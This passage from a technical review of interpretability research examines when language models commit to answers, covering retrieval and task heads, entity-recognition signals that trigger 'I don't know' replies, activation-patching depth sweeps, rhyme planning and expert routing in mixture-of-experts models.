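The separation was incomplete, since removing in-context heads also made answers from memory worse, even though there was no passage to read. Kahardipraja and colleagues attribute this to heads that process the question. They divided the in-context heads into task heads, which respond mainly to the question and are most important in the middle layers, and retrieval heads, which respond mainly to the answer in the passage and are most important in deeper layers.

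Three experiments tested these roles in Llama:

- Task-head outputs from a question about, say, a person's occupation went into a biography with no question attached. The model then gave the right detail in 95% of cases, compared with 18% when the outputs came from random heads.
- Parametric-head outputs from a prompt about one person went into a question about another. The model gave the first person's details in 39% of cases, compared with 7% for random heads.
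- Increasing the retrieval heads' attention to a poem title hidden in a biography made the model copy the title in 93% of cases, compared with 16% for random heads.

The task-head outputs are enough to transfer a question, which is more evidence that models can represent a task separately from its answer. But the "task" here is the detail requested, such as an occupation or a birthplace. The model could get that detail from the passage or from memory, so these heads don't by themselves determine which source it uses.

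Kahardipraja and colleagues also trained a probe on the retrieval heads to tell whether the model was copying or recalling. It scored 0.94 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its input was how strongly each retrieval head promoted the output token, so it detects copying that is already happening. A monitor could use the probe to identify an answer's source, but the result gives little evidence of when the model chose that source.

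### Reciting a phrase and recalling a fact

A model may recall an answer by completing a phrase it has seen often enough to reproduce word for word, or by connecting a name with a fact. An early informal experiment on GPT2-XL compared about 40 prompts of both kinds using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The experimenter damaged the prediction by adding random noise to one word's embedding, then restored the clean state at one position and layer at a time. If restoring the last token's state from a certain depth upward recovered the answer, the necessary information had normally reached that token by that depth.

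| Kind of prompt | Example and completion | Layers of transfer, of 48 | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | ".co." → "uk" | 7–13 | 15–27% |
| Common English phrase | "From Wikipedia, the free" → "encyclopedia" | 15–22 | 31–46% |
| Fact | "The capital city of Wales is called" → "Cardiff" | 25–35 | 52–73% |

The differences are large, and they persisted under moderate changes in the noise level. The range of layers for facts also includes the layer of the memory head that Yu and colleagues found in GPT2-XL. But the experimenter chose the prompts by hand, and the model was generally more confident about the fixed phrases than about the facts, so confidence or some other property of the prompts could explain part of the difference. The noise was also strong enough to produce inputs unlike anything in the training data.

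Restoring the state at the last token was enough to recover the answer. The experiment didn't test whether such a state can make the model recite or recall in a different prompt, so it provides no evidence about selection. The prompts also didn't make reciting and recalling compete.

A gradual process can explain the result without a switch. Attention heads at the last token may collect information as soon as it is available in a suitable form. Linking ".co." to "uk" takes little processing, while the model may need many layers to assemble information about Wales.

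### Recognising a name

Declining to answer because of missing knowledge is different from refusing a harmful request. The model says something like "I don't have that information" when it could have given a plausible guess. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal that could control this choice in Gemma 2 2B.

They tested the model on basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They discarded the names in between.

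To search the model's states, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a state as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, which is either active or inactive on a given token. At the last token of each name, they calculated

separation = share of known names on which the latent is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

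Each known-name latent was scored by taking the share of known names on which it was active and subtracting the share of unknown names on which it was active. A latent active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8. For unknown-name latents, the subtraction was reversed. The scores rose until about layer 9 of 26, or 35% of the depth, and then levelled off. The best latents worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on "LeBron James", and another on the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

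Ferrando and colleagues then changed these signals in the chat version of the model. Strengthening the unknown-name latent made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could make it decline a question about a famous player. Preventing the model from writing in the unknown-name latent's direction greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name latent reduced them only slightly, but sometimes made the model invent an answer about a player who doesn't exist.

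The dictionaries came from the base model, which its developers had not yet trained to decline such questions. The later training apparently reused an existing signal for familiar names.

Part of the mechanism is a set of attention heads in layers 18 and 20 that fetch facts about a name and attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name latent reduced this attention even for known names. An early signal that a name is unknown can therefore restrict recall roughly ten layers later.

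Whether a name is familiar can be detected about a third of the way through the model, and strengthening the unknown-name signal is enough to cause a refusal. But the added vectors were about twice as large as the residual stream and were also added to the tokens after the question, so the model may not normally make the choice at the name alone. Ferrando and colleagues found similar but weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and didn't look for a depth at which refusal becomes irreversible.

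### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude Haiku 3.5, found that the model declines to answer by default. A "can't answer" circuit is active unless features for known names inhibit it. "Michael Jordan" activates those features, so the model answers.

This is more like a switch than the contest between two cities, because the known-name features can block the refusal without promoting "basketball". But the switch responds to the name, when it should depend on whether the model has the particular fact. In the study's example, the name of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, is familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the requested fact. The model can then give a plausible but false answer.

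The invented scores below show how this can happen. Declining scores 3 when the name is unknown, and a known name lowers that score by 4.

| Question | Known-name signal | Score for declining | Score for best answer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous player, stored fact | 1 | −1 | 5 | Correct answer |
| Made-up player | 0 | 3 | 1 | Declines |
| Familiar researcher, missing fact | 1 | −1 | 1 | Invented answer |

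The best available answer is equally weak in the last two rows. The model declines in one and guesses in the other only because the name there is familiar.

Word order can make the problem unavoidable at the name. If a prompt names Karpathy before asking for one of his papers, the model's state at his name can't yet reflect the question. At a later token, the model would have to combine the name with the request and check whether it has recalled anything reliable. The experiments on Gemma largely avoid this problem because Ferrando and colleagues discarded names about which the model got only one fact right.

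The accounts of Gemma and Claude also differ in the model's default behaviour. In Gemma, an unknown-name signal pushes the model towards declining, though the unmodified model still answered many questions about unknown names. In Claude, refusal is already active, and a known-name signal has to remove it. Differences in training or method could explain this. Anthropic's diagrams of how features influence each other don't trace what causes an attention head to attend to a particular token, so they would miss the attention effect found in Gemma.

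Ferrando and colleagues found a signal at a later position that could reflect the missing fact. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model with 18 layers, they examined layer 13 at the tokens just before the reply, where the state can draw on the whole question. One latent, which is also active on text about undisclosed or unknown information, separated upcoming wrong answers from correct ones with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. They had removed refusals from this test, so the model answered every question in it, including those for which the signal indicated a likely error.

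## The depth at which interventions stop changing the outcome

Strengthening the unknown-name signal in Gemma makes the model decline a question, but this doesn't show how late in the forward pass the choice can still be changed. Researchers test that with a depth sweep, making the same change at each layer in turn until it no longer affects the output.

The output can shift without switching, so many sweeps use a graded measure. Bhattacharyya and Wein, whose models fill in "able" or "unable", calculate

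effect at layer l = (D_patched − D_base) / (D_source − D_base)

where D is the score of "able" minus the score of "unable". The base run receives the patch, and the source run supplies it. Suppose "able" leads by 3 in the base run and trails by 3 in the source run. A patch that leaves it trailing by 1.5 has an effect of (−1.5 − 3) / (−3 − 3) = 0.75. An effect of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it transferred the whole difference.

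### When the information has moved

In a hypothetical 20-layer model given the prompt "The capital of Poland is", attention heads in layer 11 copy information from the token "Poland" to the last token, "is". A researcher patches in states from "The capital of Hungary is", first at the country token and then at the last token.

| State patched after layer | Output with patch at the country | Output with patch at the last token |
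|---|---|---|
| 4 | Budapest | Warsaw |
| 10 | Budapest | Warsaw |
| 11 | Warsaw | Budapest |
| 20 | Warsaw | Budapest |

From layer 11, at 55% of the depth, intervening at the country's position no longer changed the answer because the information had moved to another position. Intervening at the new position could still change the answer up to the end of the forward pass, so a researcher who tested only the country's position would wrongly conclude that the answer was irreversible by then.

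The last row would look the same for any model and any task, because no attention head remains after the final layer to read the country. A sweep at an earlier token must therefore end in failure, and that failure isn't evidence that the answer is fixed. Replacing the states at all positions, by contrast, always succeeds, because the rest of the run is then identical to the source run. Between these extremes, the result depends on which tokens the experimenter patches.

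Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, measured such a move in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. They gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in a word such as "fright", and had it write the second. They replaced the state at the rhyme word, or at the newline after it, with the state from a run where the line ended in "fear", and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear".

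Patching the rhyme word worked well in the early layers and lost most of its effect around layer 30. At about the same depth, patching the newline began to work, and at layer 33 it changed the rhyme in 63% of samples. That estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%. Steering vectors showed the same crossover, and applying them at the newline in layers 30 to 40 changed 85–95% of rhymes. Testing only the rhyme word would have suggested that the model commits at 48% of its depth, although the rhyme was still easy to change one or two tokens later.

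Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 account for most of the transfer. At the newline, three of them attend almost exclusively to the rhyme word. Ma and Rui recorded what the five heads wrote at the newline when only the rhyme word's state had changed, then inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, which was about 90% of the effect of replacing the newline's entire state.

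Intervening at the newline had no clear effect in any of the other 13 models tested, which had up to 70 billion parameters. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B kept relying on the rhyme word itself. In both, a probe could still read the coming rhyme at the newline, even though that information did not determine the output.

### Rhyme planning from Claude to open models

Interest in couplets comes from an experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Anthropic's researchers analysed the model with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that represents MLP activity as a large set of simpler features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, before the model wrote any of the second line.

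The researchers suppressed both features and injected one for "green", intervening on one token at a time. The ending changed only when they intervened at the newline. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a planned word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

This sweep varies the position in the text rather than the layer. It shows that Claude can choose a word several tokens, and therefore several forward passes, before writing it. Claude is choosing part of the answer rather than which mechanism to use, although the planned word can also affect the words that lead up to it.

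That last effect is part of how Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. A model plans if its internal representation of a future word causes it to produce both that word and a context that fits it. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", the model has to choose "an" before it writes the noun.

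All five models usually produced "a" where it was correct. Only the largest produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the two smallest always chose "a". Switching off the features for the planned noun reduced correct uses of "an". When a model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying these features by five often corrected it, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The effect was much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed, so the noun's features act partly through later features that promote "a" or "an".

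The evidence was weaker for couplets, which require planning over a longer distance. The larger Qwen models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but the planned rhyme did not shape the words before it.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) used steering vectors instead of transcoders. Adding a vector for another rhyme family at the end of the first line can shift the rhyme of the second. In Gemma 2 9B this worked at both the last word and the newline, but in Llama 3.1 8B it did not work at the newline. Sparse-autoencoder latents in the two models fit this difference. One in Gemma is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the newline after a first line with that rhyme, but not on the newline after the second line, when the couplet is complete. A similar latent in Llama is not active on newlines.

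Planning at the newline doesn't depend on size alone. Gemma 2 9B appears to do it, while Ma and Rui found no sign of it in Gemma 3 12B or a 70B Llama model. The studies also used different methods, and a steering vector can push a state further than a patch from a real run would.

### The claim of irrevocable commitment

Jacopin goes further than these studies by claiming that transformers commit early, that particular attention heads sustain the commitment, and that no later layer corrects a wrong commitment. He calls this pattern "prolepsis". He tested Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers). In July 2026 he published a corrected version that narrows several of the original claims.

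The rhyme prompts are four-line poems that stop before the final word. In one, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth breaks off after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the transcoder features for words ending in "-out" and injected one for "around", intervening on one token at a time. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 except when the intervention was on the last token, which raised it to 0.457.

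He repeated this in Gemma for 136 pairings of a prompt with a substitute rhyme. The effect peaked at the last token in 95 of them (70%), but the substitute rhyme reached a probability of at least 0.1 in only nine.

The spike has the same shape as the one Anthropic found in Claude, but it occurs at the last token before the rhyme rather than at a newline several words earlier. A vector added at the last token can raise a word's score directly, whether or not the model has planned anything.

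A follow-up paper, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), tested this explanation with random features. In 19 of 20 draws across the two models, the random feature also had its largest effect on its own associated word at the last token. But no random feature raised its word's probability above 0.003, while the rhyme features reached 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama. The spike therefore occurs where almost any added vector has the most influence, and only its size is specific to the rhyme features.

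The follow-up also tested the newline in Anthropic's setting, where the model still has a whole line to write. Injecting "around" at the newline made Gemma start the line with that word in 703 of 720 samples but did not redirect the rhyme. Jacopin then replaced the newline's state at every layer with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be chance.

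His correction therefore describes the newline as having no causal effect in these models. They may still choose the rhyme before the last moment, because the patch left the original rhyme word in the prompt. The model could still read it there, as most of Ma and Rui's models did.

#### The heads and the failed reversal

To find out how the choice reaches the output, Jacopin changed the features at the rhyme word, "about", and measured how much attention each of Gemma's 208 heads paid to that word from the output position. Attention changed most in head 5 of layer 21, where it fell from 0.316 to 0.270. It rose from 0.107 to 0.134 in a layer 20 head and rose slightly in a layer 17 head.

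Jacopin concludes that these heads carry the decision. But the measurements come from a single prompt, and a change in attention shows only that a head responds to the intervention, not that the output depends on the head. In the position sweep, the same intervention at "about" left the probability of "around" at its baseline.

Jacopin then tried to reverse a choice. While injecting "around" at the last token from layer 22 onward, he also injected a feature for "back" at the same token in layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the strength. The probability of "back" never rose above 0.00002, while that of "around" increased slightly, from 0.457 to 0.509. The attention of the head in layer 21 did not change, which he takes as further evidence that the commitment is fixed.

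This last observation is uninformative, because layer 21 runs before layers 23 to 25, so an injection at those layers can't affect it within the same forward pass. The rest of the test is weak too. The experiment kept adding "around" in every layer from 22 to the end, so it was not the model's own choice. Jacopin also varied the strength of the opposing injection but not the layer where it started. Without a successful injection at an earlier layer for comparison, the failure doesn't show that a choice had become irreversible between the two depths.

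Jacopin acknowledges that residual streams may resist late reversal in general, even without a special circuit to protect the choice. Addition and normalisation both tend to preserve the stream's dominant directions, so once one token is far ahead, later layers may refine the prediction rather than overturn it. He argues that the task-specific heads suggest dedicated circuitry, but the evidence for those heads is too weak to decide between the two explanations.

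Late interventions also have fewer layers left to amplify them. In Gemma, injecting a feature from layer 16 raised the target word's probability about 160,000-fold, while injecting one from layer 25 raised it 610-fold. Because these were different features, depth may not explain the whole gap. A better test would apply the same late intervention to an equally strong prediction that involved no planned rhyme. If that prediction were just as hard to change, the difficulty would not be due to prolepsis.

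#### A minimum depth for commitment

The original paper also proposed that commitment requires more than 16 layers. When examined with the logit lens, rhyme words appeared at layer 14 in Gemma and remained until the output. In Llama, they appeared in the middle layers but disappeared by the last layer. Skipping Gemma's layers 22 to 25 eliminated all rhymes in ten couplets.

But the unmodified model had rhymed in only two of ten couplets. If its true rate were 20%, it would produce ten couplets without a rhyme about 11% of the time without skipping any layers. Skipping only layers 24 and 25 raised the count to eight, so the last layers do more than preserve an earlier choice. Gemma and Llama also differ in their training data, tokenizers and attention design. The corrected version presents the threshold as a hypothesis, which researchers could test by comparing models that have different depths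 but the same training.

### Factual recall, and whether 75% is early

Jacopin's other task was factual recall in Llama 3.2 1B, with 89 pairs of prompts for which the model knew both answers. He replaced the states at the subject's tokens in one prompt with those from the other, and grouped the results into blocks of four layers. The patches changed 22.5% of outputs in layers 0 to 3, 17.6% in layers 8 to 11, and none of the 596 outputs in layers 12 to 15. Across the whole experiment, about half of the changed outputs were exactly the other prompt's answer.

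The drop from 17.6% to zero shows that the output no longer depends on the subject's tokens. He concludes that the factual decision is irrevocable by layer 12, but these patches are at the subject, so the result would be the same if the information had moved to the last token, as in the invented example about Poland. The answer might still be possible to change there.

Another result in the same paper suggests that interventions in late layers can still change factual answers. Adding the difference between the states for France and Germany changed "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39%, no matter which layer it was added to.

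Even if the choice were irreversible from layer 12, that would be 75% of the way through a 16-layer model. By comparison, the translation examples stopped being necessary in Llama 7B at 44–56% of its depth. The success of patches in the first layers means that the outcome could still be changed there, so it isn't evidence of an earlier commitment.

"Early" describes Anthropic's finding much better than Jacopin's, because Claude had a rhyme in place several words before it was due. In Jacopin's experiments, the rhyme prompts end one token before the answer, and the injection of "around" starts at 85% of Gemma's depth. The claim that nothing corrects a choice afterwards is also too broad for normal runs. In the *Darkness Visible* data, for example, some correct predictions ranked first and later lost that position.

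### Conditional rules

*Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026), a study of logical rules, has the same difficulty. Chauhan and colleagues used GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, all fine-tuned to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules with "true", "false" or "unknown". In a rule such as "If Dave is nice then he is happy", they replaced the state at "happy" with the state at "great" from another prompt, then asked the model whether Dave was great.

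Patching the first layer of GPT-2 produced an answer that matched the substituted rule about 50% of the time. By layer 6 of 12, the rate was only about 5%. In DeepSeek the rate started near 30% and fell around layer 4, and in Gemma it started near 25% and fell around layer 7. But with rules of the form "All blue things are nice", the rate never dropped below about 40% at any layer in the three models.

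Chauhan and colleagues suggest that models commit early to the conclusion of an "if" rule but return to an "all" rule in every layer. They call this interpretation speculative, and the results for "all" rules give a strong reason to doubt it. A patch at "nice" after the final layer can't affect the answer, so a 40% success rate there must be the rate at which the model gives the expected answer without the patch. The rate was constant across the layers in DeepSeek and Gemma, which suggests that the patches had little effect at any depth.

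For "if" rules, the patches clearly had an effect in the early layers, but they may again have failed later because the information had moved. Another of the study's experiments shows how this could happen. In DeepSeek, patching the first sentence of the prompt lost much of its effect at layer 4. At the same layer, the success rate for patching the full stop after the sentence jumped from just over 20% to about 60%, then fell back. GPT-2 showed a similar pattern around layer 4. The sentence's information had apparently moved to the full stop and then onward. In Gemma, patching the full stop had almost no effect, so the information must take another route.

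### "So" and "yet"

Bhattacharyya and Wein intervened across layers at two positions, the word "so" or "yet" and the last token, which makes their results easier to interpret. In Llama 3 8B, the effect shifts from the first position to the second around layer 15 of 32 (47% depth). Gemma 3 27B has a similar crossover at almost the same relative depth.

They infer that higher layers mostly pass the decision on, because patches there no longer reverse it. This is consistent with their patches to the output of a single attention layer, which had a brief effect in the middle layers and little effect later. But such a patch replaces only what one layer adds and leaves everything that earlier layers have written to the residual stream. Replacing the last token's entire state flips the answer even after the final layer, so the answer can still be reversed at that depth. Layer 15 is where that state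 becomes sufficient to flip the answer.

The flip also doesn't show whether the state at layer 15 contains the relation between the clauses or just the word "unable". The connective doesn't determine the answer by itself. For someone who slept well, "so" leads to "able" to run and "yet" leads to "unable", but for someone who breaks rules, "so" leads to "unable" to join the team and "yet" leads to "able". Bhattacharyya and Wein included both kinds of sentence but always patched between two sentences with opposite answers, so transferring the relation would often give the same result as transferring the answer word.

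A different pair of prompts could separate the choice of relation from the choice of word. "He slept well, yet he was" and "She breaks rules, so she was" both lead to "unable". A researcher could patch the last token's state from the second sentence into the first. If that state carries only the causal relation, the model should treat sleeping well as a cause and output "able". If it already carries the answer, the output should remain "unable". Finding a range of layers where the patch produces "able" would show that the model selects the relation before it fixes the word.

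## Expert routing in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model makes part of the selection of computation explicit. In most of its layers, a set of separate networks called experts replaces the single MLP of an ordinary transformer. A small component called the router selects a few experts for each token, and the rest don't run. Researchers can record which experts the router selects, whereas in an ordinary transformer they need probes and patches to find out which components the output depends on.

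Most leading models now use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design. According to *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026), the ten top-ranked models with published architectures on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard were all MoE models. Kimi-K3, one of the largest open MoE models, has 896 experts in each of 92 layers and runs 16 of them per token.

Choosing experts is narrower than selecting a task or mechanism. It determines which weights process one token in one layer, while all the attention heads still run. Those weights need not correspond to a mechanism such as copying or recall.

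### How a router chooses

The router multiplies the token's state by a matrix, keeps the k highest scores and turns them into weights:

g = P h

S = the k experts with the highest scores in g

w_i = e^(g_i) / Σ_(j in S) e^(g_j), for each expert i in S

output = Σ_(i in S) w_i · E_i(h)

Here h is the residual stream after the layer's attention step, rescaled. The matrix P has one row per expert, and E_i is the network of expert i. The layer adds the output to the residual stream, as it would the output of an ordinary MLP.

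In a hypothetical layer with four experts and k = 2, the state is h = (2, 1). The rows of P are (1, 0) for expert A, (0, 1) for B, (1, 1) for C and (−1, 1) for D.

| Expert | Score | Weight | Expert's output | Weighted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.27 | (1, 0) | (0.27, 0) |
| B | 1 | not chosen | none | none |
| C | 3 | 0.73 | (−1, 1) | (−0.73, 0.73) |
| D | −1 | not chosen | none | none |

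The two weighted outputs add up to (−0.46, 0.73), so the state after this layer is (1.54, 1.73), if rescaling is ignored.

The next layer has its own router and its own experts, unrelated to A, B, C and D. Its router scores the new state without any record of the previous picks. Suppose its matrix contains the same numbers as the previous router's, but for experts E, F, G and H. The scores are then 1.54, 1.73, 3.27 and 0.19, so the router picks G and F. With the old state it would have picked G and E.

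No single routing decision fixes the whole path. Each choice is final for its own layer, because that layer doesn't run again, but it affects later choices only through what the chosen experts add to the residual stream. The example also shows that routing is discontinuous, since a moderate change in the state swapped one expert for another because E and F had similar scores.

Some models calculate the weights from the scores of all the experts, and some add shared experts that run on every token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a variant in which a fixed function of the token's ID number determines the experts in the first several layers. The choice of experts in those layers is therefore settled before the forward pass begins and doesn't depend on context. The experts' input still depends on context, because attention runs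 before them, so their output does too.

### Does routing follow the token or its context?

Learned routers could in principle end up working much like DeepSeek's fixed function, and Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) concluded in *OpenMoE* that theirs had. They trained a family of open MoE models with up to 34 billion parameters and recorded which of 32 experts received each token. Tokens such as "ed" and "an" went to the same few experts in all kinds of sentences. One expert received "have", "has" and "had", and another received "can", "will" and "would". Routing differed little between subjects, and Xue and colleagues explained most of the differences by token frequency. For example, one expert seemed to specialize in mathematics and code because it handled "=" and line breaks.

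They called this context-independent specialisation. The plots come from the third MoE layer, but they saw no significant differences between layers.

They also found that the assignments formed early in training. The routing of "ed" and "an" was almost identical in successive checkpoints, even after the training objective changed and the share of program code was cut from 52% to 20%. "Early" here refers to training rather than the forward pass. A router whose weights stopped changing near the start of training would still pick experts at its own layer each time the model runs.

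#### Evidence for context

Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas (2024), in *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context*, tested the claim on Switch Transformers, older models with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. They compared how similarly a model routes two words with how similar people judge the words to be. In the encoder, the average correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.38 when the words appeared in sentences instead of alone. In the decoder, it rose only from 0.21 to 0.23, and results varied widely with the number of experts. Context's influence grew through the encoder's early layers and peaked in the middle. Most current language models resemble the decoder more than the encoder, so these results only partly rebut the claim.

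Evidence from newer models is stronger. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* traced 500 occurrences of the colon through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The colon took visibly different paths in Python type annotations, in clock times and before explanations. Individual experts responded to unrelated concepts, so the difference appeared only in the sequence of experts selected across layers.

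Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, tested the word "apple" in an everyday context and a programming context. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the two uses shared many experts in the first layer and fewer in later layers. A six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts showed the same trend. Wang and colleagues suggest that Xue and colleagues got a different result because their models had not been trained enough.

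That explanation is plausible but untested. The 8-billion-parameter OpenMoE model was weak, scoring 26.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. But Xue and colleagues found the same dependence on token identity in DeepSeek-MoE, another lab's model, so a flaw in one training run doesn't fully explain it. They did not find it in Mixtral. They suspected that Mixtral's developers had copied a trained dense model's MLPs into the experts, which would leave the experts similar to one another.

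#### Why depth matters

Much of the disagreement disappears once routing is measured layer by layer. A router is a linear map, so for two tokens with states h_1 and h_2,

‖P h_1 − P h_2‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h_1 − h_2‖

where ‖P‖ is the most that P can stretch a vector. Similar states must therefore get similar scores. Wang and colleagues derived a tighter version of this bound and confirmed the pattern in the middle layers of five models. Early states depend more on the token itself and later ones more on its context, so the routing should shift in the same way.

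Measurements on code generation fit this account. In *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026), routing similarity in the first layer was 0.828 between occurrences of the same token and about 0.09 between different tokens. In layers 14 to 20, routing became less similar for occurrences of the same token and more similar for different tokens.

Two very different states can also get similar router scores, because any difference that P maps to zero has no effect on the scores. Wang and colleagues observed many such pairs. A shared set of experts is therefore weak evidence that a model processes two inputs the same way.

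*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) reports that the experts selected for "bank" were 86% different between "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". The model has 1,024 very small experts in each of eight layers, and selects four of them three times per layer. Two sets of four that share one expert contain seven distinct experts, so they overlap by 1/7, or 14%, which matches the reported 86% difference. The result may therefore reflect only a handful of selections. It shows that context can change which experts process a token, but one word in two phrases doesn't give a typical rate.

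Ternovtsii and Bilak also measured how unevenly each layer used its experts, with a Gini coefficient that is 0 when all experts are equally busy. The coefficient fell from 0.56 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the early routers were more selective. This trend doesn't seem to hold for every model. In *Who Should Own the Expert Cache?*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the routing of Kimi-K3 on four kinds of text. The eight busiest experts received 3.9% of the picks in the first routed layer, 10.7% in the last and up to 18.0% in between, so the first routed layer was the least selective by this measure.

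#### What a path reveals

Because routing depends on the hidden state, the experts chosen for a token can reveal information about that state, as a probe does. Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, trained a classifier to predict a token's part of speech using only the experts selected for it in each layer. Accuracy ranged from 0.75 to 0.89 across six models. In three of them, leaving out the first layers lowered accuracy more than leaving out the last ones, so the early routing choices carried more information about part of speech.

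The result doesn't show that the routers analyse grammar. Guessing each word's most common part of speech was right 91% of the time, so a path that merely identified the word could explain the whole result.

The experts a model uses while reading a prompt also do little to predict which ones it will use while writing. Wang and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts in its deeper layers for an exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon. Once the model began to answer the question, its routing moved away from this shared pattern. Removing 20 of the 32 experts from each of the last two layers raised the loss by less than 10% on prompts, but substantially on text that included a reply. Wang and colleagues suspect that states in the late layers mostly represent the coming output, which in this model always begins with similar formulaic tokens.

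### Predicting the next layer's experts

Knowing how early the routing is settled could help engineers run large models faster. A large model's experts often don't fit in a graphics processor's memory, and fetching one on demand can take longer than running it. If a program could predict the next layer's experts, it could fetch them while the current layer is still computing.

*MoE-CORE* (2026) describes the usual method, which runs the router of layer l+1 early, on the state h_l that the router of layer l has just received.

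predicted scores = P_(l+1) h_l

actual scores = P_(l+1) h_(l+1)

The new state is the old state plus the outputs of layer l's experts and layer l+1's attention heads. Recall is the share of the experts picked by the router that the prediction included. In the example with four experts, the prediction from the old state is G and E, while the router picks G and F, so recall is 50%.

For Kimi-K3, Si and colleagues report that a predictor using the next layer's router weights achieved an average recall of 64.7%, compared with 1.8% for guessing 16 of 896 experts at random. Recall ranged from 1% to 84% depending on the layer. The prediction was useless in the worst layer, and no layer's picks were completely determined by the state one layer earlier. Si and colleagues add that errors compound when predicting further ahead.

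Other papers report higher figures on easier problems. *In-depth Analysis on Caching and Pre-fetching in Mixture of Experts Offloading* (2025) reports 84.6% recall, but only on a single prompt that asked a model to introduce itself. In *LayerScope*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict the next layer's experts. They report more than 90% accuracy for the top four and cite an earlier system, SiDA, with a hit rate above 90% on Switch-Base-128, a Switch Transformer with 128 experts per MoE layer. SiDA uses a hash-based method to predict experts from the tokens' embeddings, so it can make its predictions before the first layer runs. Switch-Base-128 uses only one expert per token, which makes SiDA's hit rate hard to compare with Kimi-K3's figure.

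#### Why prediction isn't commitment

It would be easy to conclude from these results that a model commits to its experts a layer or more in advance. But there is a simpler explanation, which Huang (2026), in *Prefetch-Steered Routing*, gives for the success of the method: the residual stream changes little from one layer to the next. Writing Δ for the change between the two states,

P_(l+1) h_(l+1) = P_(l+1) h_l + P_(l+1) Δ

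If the second term is small, the ranking stays nearly the same and the prediction succeeds. *Accelerating Mixture-of-Expert Inference with Adaptive Expert Split Mechanism* (2025) relies on the same approximation. In the comparisons in *LayerScope*, this method worked best in the middle layers, where neighbouring states were most alike, which is consistent with the approximation.

The prediction describes what usually happens without intervention. If commitment means irreversibility, the pick would also have to stay the same after a change to the state between the two layers. The prediction doesn't show this, because the next router would score the altered state and could pick differently.

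Two further results show that predictable routing is weak evidence of early commitment. In Kimi-K3, 32–36% of a token's expert picks repeat those of the previous token in the same layer, so a program can predict about a third of the routing from the previous token's forward pass, before the model has processed the current token. In the first layers of DeepSeek-V4, a lookup table would predict every pick, even though the model hasn't yet computed anything about the task.

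*LayerScope* makes a stronger theoretical claim, that a token's state and its current experts determine the next layer's experts because the model's weights are constant. This overlooks attention, which brings in information from other tokens before the next router runs. Including those tokens would make the claim correct but uninformative. The prompt determines the entire forward pass, so by that standard a model would commit to every computation before its first layer.

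#### Running the predicted experts

Huang also tested running the predicted experts instead of the ones the router would pick, using OLMoE, which has 16 layers and picks 8 of 64 experts in each. The choice of experts came from one layer earlier, but the weights still came from the real router. The MMLU score fell by 1.3 points, from 52.4, and the average over eight benchmarks fell by 0.4 points.

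The state one layer earlier is therefore nearly enough to choose suitable experts. The predictions may have been mostly right, or the wrongly chosen experts may have been close substitutes. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't show whether suitable experts can be chosen more than one layer ahead.

Many routing choices are also near-ties. When Huang ran OLMoE in two implementations with identical weights, the selected experts differed for 4.75% of token-layer pairs, purely because of rounding. The two implementations scored 32.8% and 33.2% on a set of mathematical word problems, but 21% of the problems were solved by only one of them. Rounding also affects other parts of the computation, so routing isn't the only possible cause of the differences in which problems were solved. Still, a change of expert that looks important on one prompt may result only from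 rounding.

### Does a different expert change the output?

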